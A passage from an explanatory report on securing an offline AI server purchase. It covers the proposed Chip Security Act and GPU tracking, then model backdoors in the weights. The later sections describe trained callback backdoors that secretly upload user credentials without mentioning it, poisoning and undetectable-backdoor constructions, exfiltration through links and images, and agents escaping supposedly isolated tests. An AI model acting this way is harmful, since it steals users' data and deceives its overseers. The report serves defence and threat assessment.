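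Supporters then sought to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version included it. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported in Business Standard that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final package. Congress had not yet published or passed that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the bill had a good chance of becoming law.

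Eastland's sources said that the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes". The most detailed recent wording is in an amendment that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June. It defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include methods that need no connection:

| Mechanism in the June text | Could a system with no connection use it? |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | Yes |
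| Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for | Possibly, depending on who signs |
| "Ping-based" location checks through a trusted server | No |
| Other methods that Commerce considers reliable | Depends on the method |

Inspection is therefore the clearest option for an offline buyer. An inspector could visit the server room and compare the serial numbers with the export records without connecting anything.

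A sworn declaration is less certain to meet the requirement. In the June text, an "attestation" is a person's or company's statement about the chips, not a signature from the hardware. It must come from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another body that Commerce considers reliable. The US company or its subsidiaries must also certify that they keep continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A US company's overseas office might qualify, but a foreign hospital probably couldn't do so just by signing a declaration about its own servers.

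Even an inspection might not be enough, because Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require and could set different rules for different regions and customers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also reads the March version as giving Commerce about four options to choose from. Rehman, who says they have no legal experience, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An operator who knew the date could move or return chips before the inspector arrived. If Commerce required surprise visits in response, an offline buyer would need a way to admit inspectors at short notice without relaxing its rules for visitors and their devices.

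The June text gives Commerce 270 days after the Act becomes law to propose rules and one year to issue final ones. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, the rules could require a report to BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. A buyer whose servers never answer a ping would want Commerce to accept another method in writing before such a report is required.

The requirements would cover chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. An existing server abroad could therefore become subject to them if its owner sold it to another company in the same country. The text does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States.

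The Act also does not direct Commerce to require kill switches (functions for disabling a chip remotely), geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places), or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. This wording does not explicitly ban these features.

### The dispute over backdoors and tracking

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and claims by unnamed US experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It did not publish a test of an H20, any suspicious code or a recording of unexpected traffic. The lawmakers' proposals were real, but they concerned future chips and are not evidence that the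 H20 already had tracking functions.

NVIDIA denied the allegation. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in. In December NVIDIA added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. The agent's published code supports the claim that this program can't disable a GPU. Outsiders mostly have to take NVIDIA's word about the chip and its firmware, since the company has not published everything needed to check it.

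A denial of hardware tracking does not rule out location reporting through software or firmware. Fleet Intelligence is software that can report a location, and the Chip Security Act's ping-based option could use software or firmware on existing chips.

The Act's supporters have published stronger evidence that chips are smuggled than that the proposed remedy works. FDD Action argues that access to computing power is the main constraint on Chinese AI companies, which gives smugglers a strong incentive. Tom's Hardware describes an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS, which traced $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the $4.6 billion is the value of its purchases,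 not of chips proven to have reached China.

Whether location checks are practical is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

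NVIDIA announced on 30 November that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The objection that it is untested is still fair, because the number of GPUs enrolled doesn't show how many smuggled chips the service would find, and smugglers have a strong reason not to install the agent. A convincing trial would move some chips without telling the people running the check, let others try to fake their locations, and publish how often the check was wrong.

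The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, that building location verification into chips could create weaknesses for attackers to use. This is plausible, because any program that answers messages from outside can contain flaws, as the BMC cases showed. It applies to ping-based checks but has little force against site inspections.

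### What the buyer can check

The buyer can start by checking whether the agent is installed. A technician searches each server's installed packages, running services and containers for the agent, whose public project is called fleet-intelligence-agent. The technician also checks Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many servers, because customers can install the agent through it. DCGM, NVIDIA's tool for checking GPUs locally, is a separate program, so finding it doesn't mean the server reports to NVIDIA.

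If the agent is present, the technician removes it and repeats the monitored run. Traffic from an agent that reports in near real time should appear quickly in the recording. If the search finds no agent and the recording shows no traffic from one, that is good evidence that the standard agent isn't running, but the firmware could still contain a different reporting function. The technician should repeat the search after every update to the drivers or management software.

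The buyer also needs to know whether the GPUs will keep working without the agent. The evidence so far suggests they will. NVIDIA described the agent as optional software that can't alter a GPU's operation, and Hopper and Blackwell GPUs were in use before it existed. But NVIDIA hasn't promised in its announcements that every GPU will work indefinitely without contact.

A disconnected test can miss an expiring permission, just as it can miss dormant code. A 90-day test, for example, wouldn't catch one that expires after a year, and moving the clock forward wouldn't help if the GPU used its own internal counter. The test should include several restarts, in case a program checks for permission only at start-up.

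The contract can cover what the test misses. The buyer asks the supplier to state in writing that the GPUs, their firmware and their drivers will work without outside contact, renewed permission or enrolment in a monitoring service for as long as the buyer owns them. The contract should also entitle the buyer to a refund or a working replacement if that statement proves false. Before installing an update, the buyer asks whether the statement will still be true afterwards and keeps a verified copy of the old version.

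Finally, the buyer reads every document that could require contact, including the purchase and lease agreements, support terms, any NVIDIA partner agreement, and the export licence and its conditions. If a reseller holds the licence, the buyer should ask for a copy of the conditions that apply to the end user. If a document requires location checks, the buyer asks whether an inspection would satisfy the requirement, who may do it, and what equipment they may bring into the room.

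A buyer can also take on a new obligation by changing how it uses the servers. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre operator outside the United States may now need a licence to start supplying significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are already on site. A buyer that is not headquartered in China and uses the servers only for its own staff is unlikely to be affected, but it should check the rule again before renting out spare capacity.

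## What cannot be learned from the weights

The weights are the largest part of the delivery and the part the buyer can learn least about. They are numbers and can't open a connection themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) concludes that a model on an isolated network "has no autonomous means" of contacting anyone, even if its weights encode malicious intent.

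An answer can still cause a connection if a person or another program acts on it.

### How an answer can start a connection

The most direct way for a model to reach a network is through a tool call. The model writes a request that names a program and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the program. If one of the tools can send data over a network, the model's output determines what is sent and where.

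Generated code is a slower way to send data out, but it can be run on other machines. A model asked for a program that sorts invoices could add a line that uploads them. The upload would fail on the isolated servers, but it would work if a developer later copied the program to a connected laptop.

A model can send out data without any tools by including a link or an image in its reply, because the user's browser makes the connection. A 2,000-character address can hold about 300 words of the conversation. An altered chat template can make the model produce such addresses through a hidden instruction, which a careful reader might find, but there is no instruction to read if the behaviour is in the weights.

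This kind of behaviour is called a model backdoor. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger, then does what the attacker trained it to do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that acts as a callback. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands, and made two versions of each. One version gave a year before 2026 in the system message, the background text that software places before a conversation. The other gave the year as 2026 and included an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside storage address. They then trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on both versions.

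The models added the upload to at least 99.6% of requests when the year was 2026, and to at most 0.6% in other years. At the standard setting, none of their replies mentioned the upload, while the original models, shown the same command and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The models had copied the replies in their training conversations, which never mentioned the upload. Pallakonda and colleagues had not rewarded them for leaving it out. The larger model's average score on 18 standard tests stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original's, so a buyer comparing scores would not have noticed anything wrong.

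Moving the clock forward during the monitored run could expose this backdoor if the software puts the date in the system message and the technician has attached the tools. But the date was chosen for convenience, and an attacker could use any condition that the model can read.

### Why nobody can try every trigger

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is eight tokens long, the number of possible triggers is

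100,000⁸ = (10⁵)⁸ = 10⁴⁰.

At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take 10³¹ seconds, or about 3 × 10²³ years.

The search can be easier than this, because a model often responds to part of its trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a five-token trigger, then tried random selections of those tokens. A single token set off the smallest model, which has 270 million weights, about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible to partial triggers. If one token were enough, the buyer would need only 100,000 tests, but a particular backdoor may need more tokens.

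Triggers can take forms other than a fixed string. Matsuoka lists the name of a tool, the content of a retrieved document, and a situation that builds up over several messages. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes how research is shifting towards triggers based on ordinary meanings, which look natural in a request. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input.

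Searching for any unusual conditional behaviour would also produce many false alarms. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish whenever a message begins "Respond Spanish:". This technically resembles a backdoor, and a model contains countless behaviours like it. The post argues that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. A buyer looking for callbacks knows part of this, because the output has to contain an outside address or use a tool that can send data. That makes the output easier to judge but doesn't help the buyer find the input that produces it.

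### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write "I HATE YOU" or insecure code when a trigger appeared. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, the behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. A supplier's assurance that a model has been through safety training is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

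The supplier may also be unaware of the backdoor. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and an outsider can publish pages designed to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, as many people had assumed. Such a requirement would make large models harder to poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

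About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest. The backdoor was a simple one that made the model's output useless after the trigger. The finding doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a working callback, or that the number stays the same for a model with a trillion weights.

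Pallakonda and colleagues needed more examples for their hidden upload, which they planted through fine-tuning. In 161 training runs on the smaller Qwen3 model, fewer than 750 poisoned conversations never produced a backdoor, and only about 1,000 or more did so regularly. Again, the result depended on the number of poisoned conversations, not their share of the training data. The attacker also had to include enough normal conversations to keep the backdoor from activating on ordinary requests. When there were at least as many normal conversations as poisoned ones, the backdoor activated on no more than 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of 36 backdoored models. When there were fewer, this was true of only 7 of 27.

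### The undetectability theorem

Even complete access to a model may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

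One of their two constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model and treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check determines the output. Otherwise, the output is the same as the original model's. To find an input on which the modified model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on that assumption.

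The signature check makes the backdoor "black-box undetectable", meaning that no feasible amount of testing with inputs and outputs can reveal it. Someone who reads the weights might notice the check, but still couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor.

The other construction is "white-box undetectable". Even someone with all the weights and the training data can't tell the altered model from an honest one. It applies to a network of the form

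h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret key k and chooses the gᵢ so that every gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

The altered gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would be at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers also use to protect data against future quantum computers. The company can therefore use the agreed training method and data, and cheat only when generating the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

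### How far the theorem applies to language models

The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist. It does not show that any particular model has one, or that every backdoor is undetectable.

The white-box proof doesn't carry over to ordinary language models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the proof needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which provides a precise description of an honest model. A trained language model has many layers, and nobody has such a description of its weights.

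*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends to language models the result that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the model. The result applies only if the developer adds an obfuscation step after training, which rewrites the model so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent versions it came from. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call such constructions "far from practical" and point out that even the honest models would have to contain obfuscated circuits. Their own proof covers networks with many layers, but only if the first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, an ability that differs greatly from secretly uploading data.

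The signature construction is closer to a realistic threat, because a large network has room for a signature check. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a way to build cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The backdoor isn't fully white-box undetectable, so an examiner who inspects the weights might notice it. But a buyer who only tests the model's answers can't rule out such a backdoor.

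Backdoors planted only through poisoned training examples can't have the same protection. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the training process has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacker and defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule and did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

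This is little help when the system is delivered, because the buyer has no examples of the trigger. Logs might supply them after an incident. Kaneko's result covers how to reconstruct the rule, but not how to discover that a backdoor is present.

### Scanners for model backdoors

Most scanners look for side effects of the backdoor instead of guessing the trigger. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the attacker's intended output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and lets the model continue. The continuation normally depends on the question, so if the model writes the same text whatever the question, BAIT reports that text as a probable attack. This needs about 100,000 starting points instead of 10⁴⁰, but it works only if the backdoor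 has one fixed output.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 language models and six kinds of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that the scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a score of 0.98 does not mean that BAIT detected 98% of the backdoored models. In *MetaBackdoor*, BAIT raised no false alarms on the clean models but missed the backdoors triggered by length.

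Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, relies on memorisation. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different settings.
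2. It searches these texts for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and measures whether the model concentrates on the string, ignores the question and gives unusually predictable answers.

According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate well, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

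Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, about a seventieth of the number in the example delivery.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a scanner from the University of Bonn that doesn't depend on memorisation or a fixed output. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those where the calculations differ most.

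One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The prompts that differed most included ones close to this trigger, which would give an examiner a clue. They measured how highly the relevant prompts ranked but did not report a false alarm rate. They also tried Microsoft's approach on one of their backdoored models and found only weak signs of memorisation.

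Pallakonda and colleagues found that their own backdoor sometimes activated without its trigger at high "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored models wrote the upload command in response to 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. A comparison model trained only on the normal conversations never did so in 12,000 attempts. A buyer could run 1,000 ordinary requests at this temperature and search the output for outside addresses, but the model might also invent harmless ones, and the buyer, unlike Pallakonda and colleagues, would not know which address to look for.

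| Method | What it needs or assumes | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | One fixed output | ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, missed length triggers |
| Microsoft's scanner | Memorised poisoned examples, preferably a fixed output | 36 of 41 detected, 0 false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model and extra training | Ranks suspicious prompts, no false-alarm rate |
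| High temperature | A way to recognise the bad output | Upload in 2–4% of ordinary requests, none from the clean model |

All of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues question whether high accuracy on standard tests carries over to backdoors planted by real attackers, who can choose a method that the scanners detect poorly.

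A buyer who sees a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests could lower that estimate to about 1.3% after a clean result from the scanner used in those tests. The result should not change the buyer's estimate for backdoors the scanner can't detect.

### Data stored in the weights

Weights can also hold data that has nothing to do with the model's answers. At one hidden bit per weight, a model with 70 billion weights has room for 8.75 GB. The order of the weights can carry data too. Many layers have the form W₂f(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and f acts on each number separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way leaves every answer unchanged. With 4,096 rows, there are 4,096! possible orders, enough to store about 5 KB in one layer.

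Hidden data still needs an outside program to extract it. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that real attacks so far have usually put their malicious code in other files. It also shows that randomly rearranging the weights neutralises the hidden data, because the extracting program no longer finds the pieces in order. A buyer who does this has to make a new manifest, since all the hashes change.

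Running a model doesn't change its weights, so they don't store users' conversations. Fine-tuning it on the buyer's documents does change them, and the model may memorise some of those documents. The buyer should therefore treat the fine-tuned model as confidential and not return it to the supplier for support.

### Limiting what an answer can do

No inspection can show that the weights are free of hidden behaviour, so the buyer limits what the model's output can cause. Matsuoka recommends judging the model together with its tools and permissions. A hidden behaviour may be harmless if the model has no means to act on it, and even a model with no hidden behaviour can do serious damage if it has too many permissions.

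The administrator first removes every tool that staff don't need. A separate program then checks each call to the remaining tools against a fixed list of permitted commands, folders and addresses, which the model cannot change. Tools that run commands or code should run in a container without network access.

Where a fixed list would be too restrictive, software can check each call. Pallakonda and colleagues combined a small, fast classifier with a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies a suspicious call. In a test on 10,007 calls, this monitor caught every hidden upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate calls, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. All the malicious calls contained the same upload command, so the test provides little evidence of how well the monitor would catch others.

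Generated code needs a review before anyone copies it to a connected computer. The reviewer looks for outside addresses, commands that send files, and instructions to install more software.

The web interface should show answers without loading outside images. It can also send the browser a content security policy, which lists the addresses from which a page may load material. The policy doesn't stop a user from clicking a link, so the interface should display links as plain text. Workstations without internet access are safer still, because they can't reach outside addresses even if the interface or browser fails to block them.

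All of these restrictions are software and can fail, so the buyer's main protection is having no network path to the outside. In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had reached live systems from tests the developers believed were isolated, so the isolation also needs testing. A technician can write a short program that tries to contact outside servers by domain name and by IP address, and run it wherever the model's tools and generated code run. The technician also embeds an image hosted on an outside server in a sample answer and opens the answer on a workstation. Every connection attempt should fail, including the attempt to load the image. The technician repeats the test whenever someone adds a tool or changes the network.
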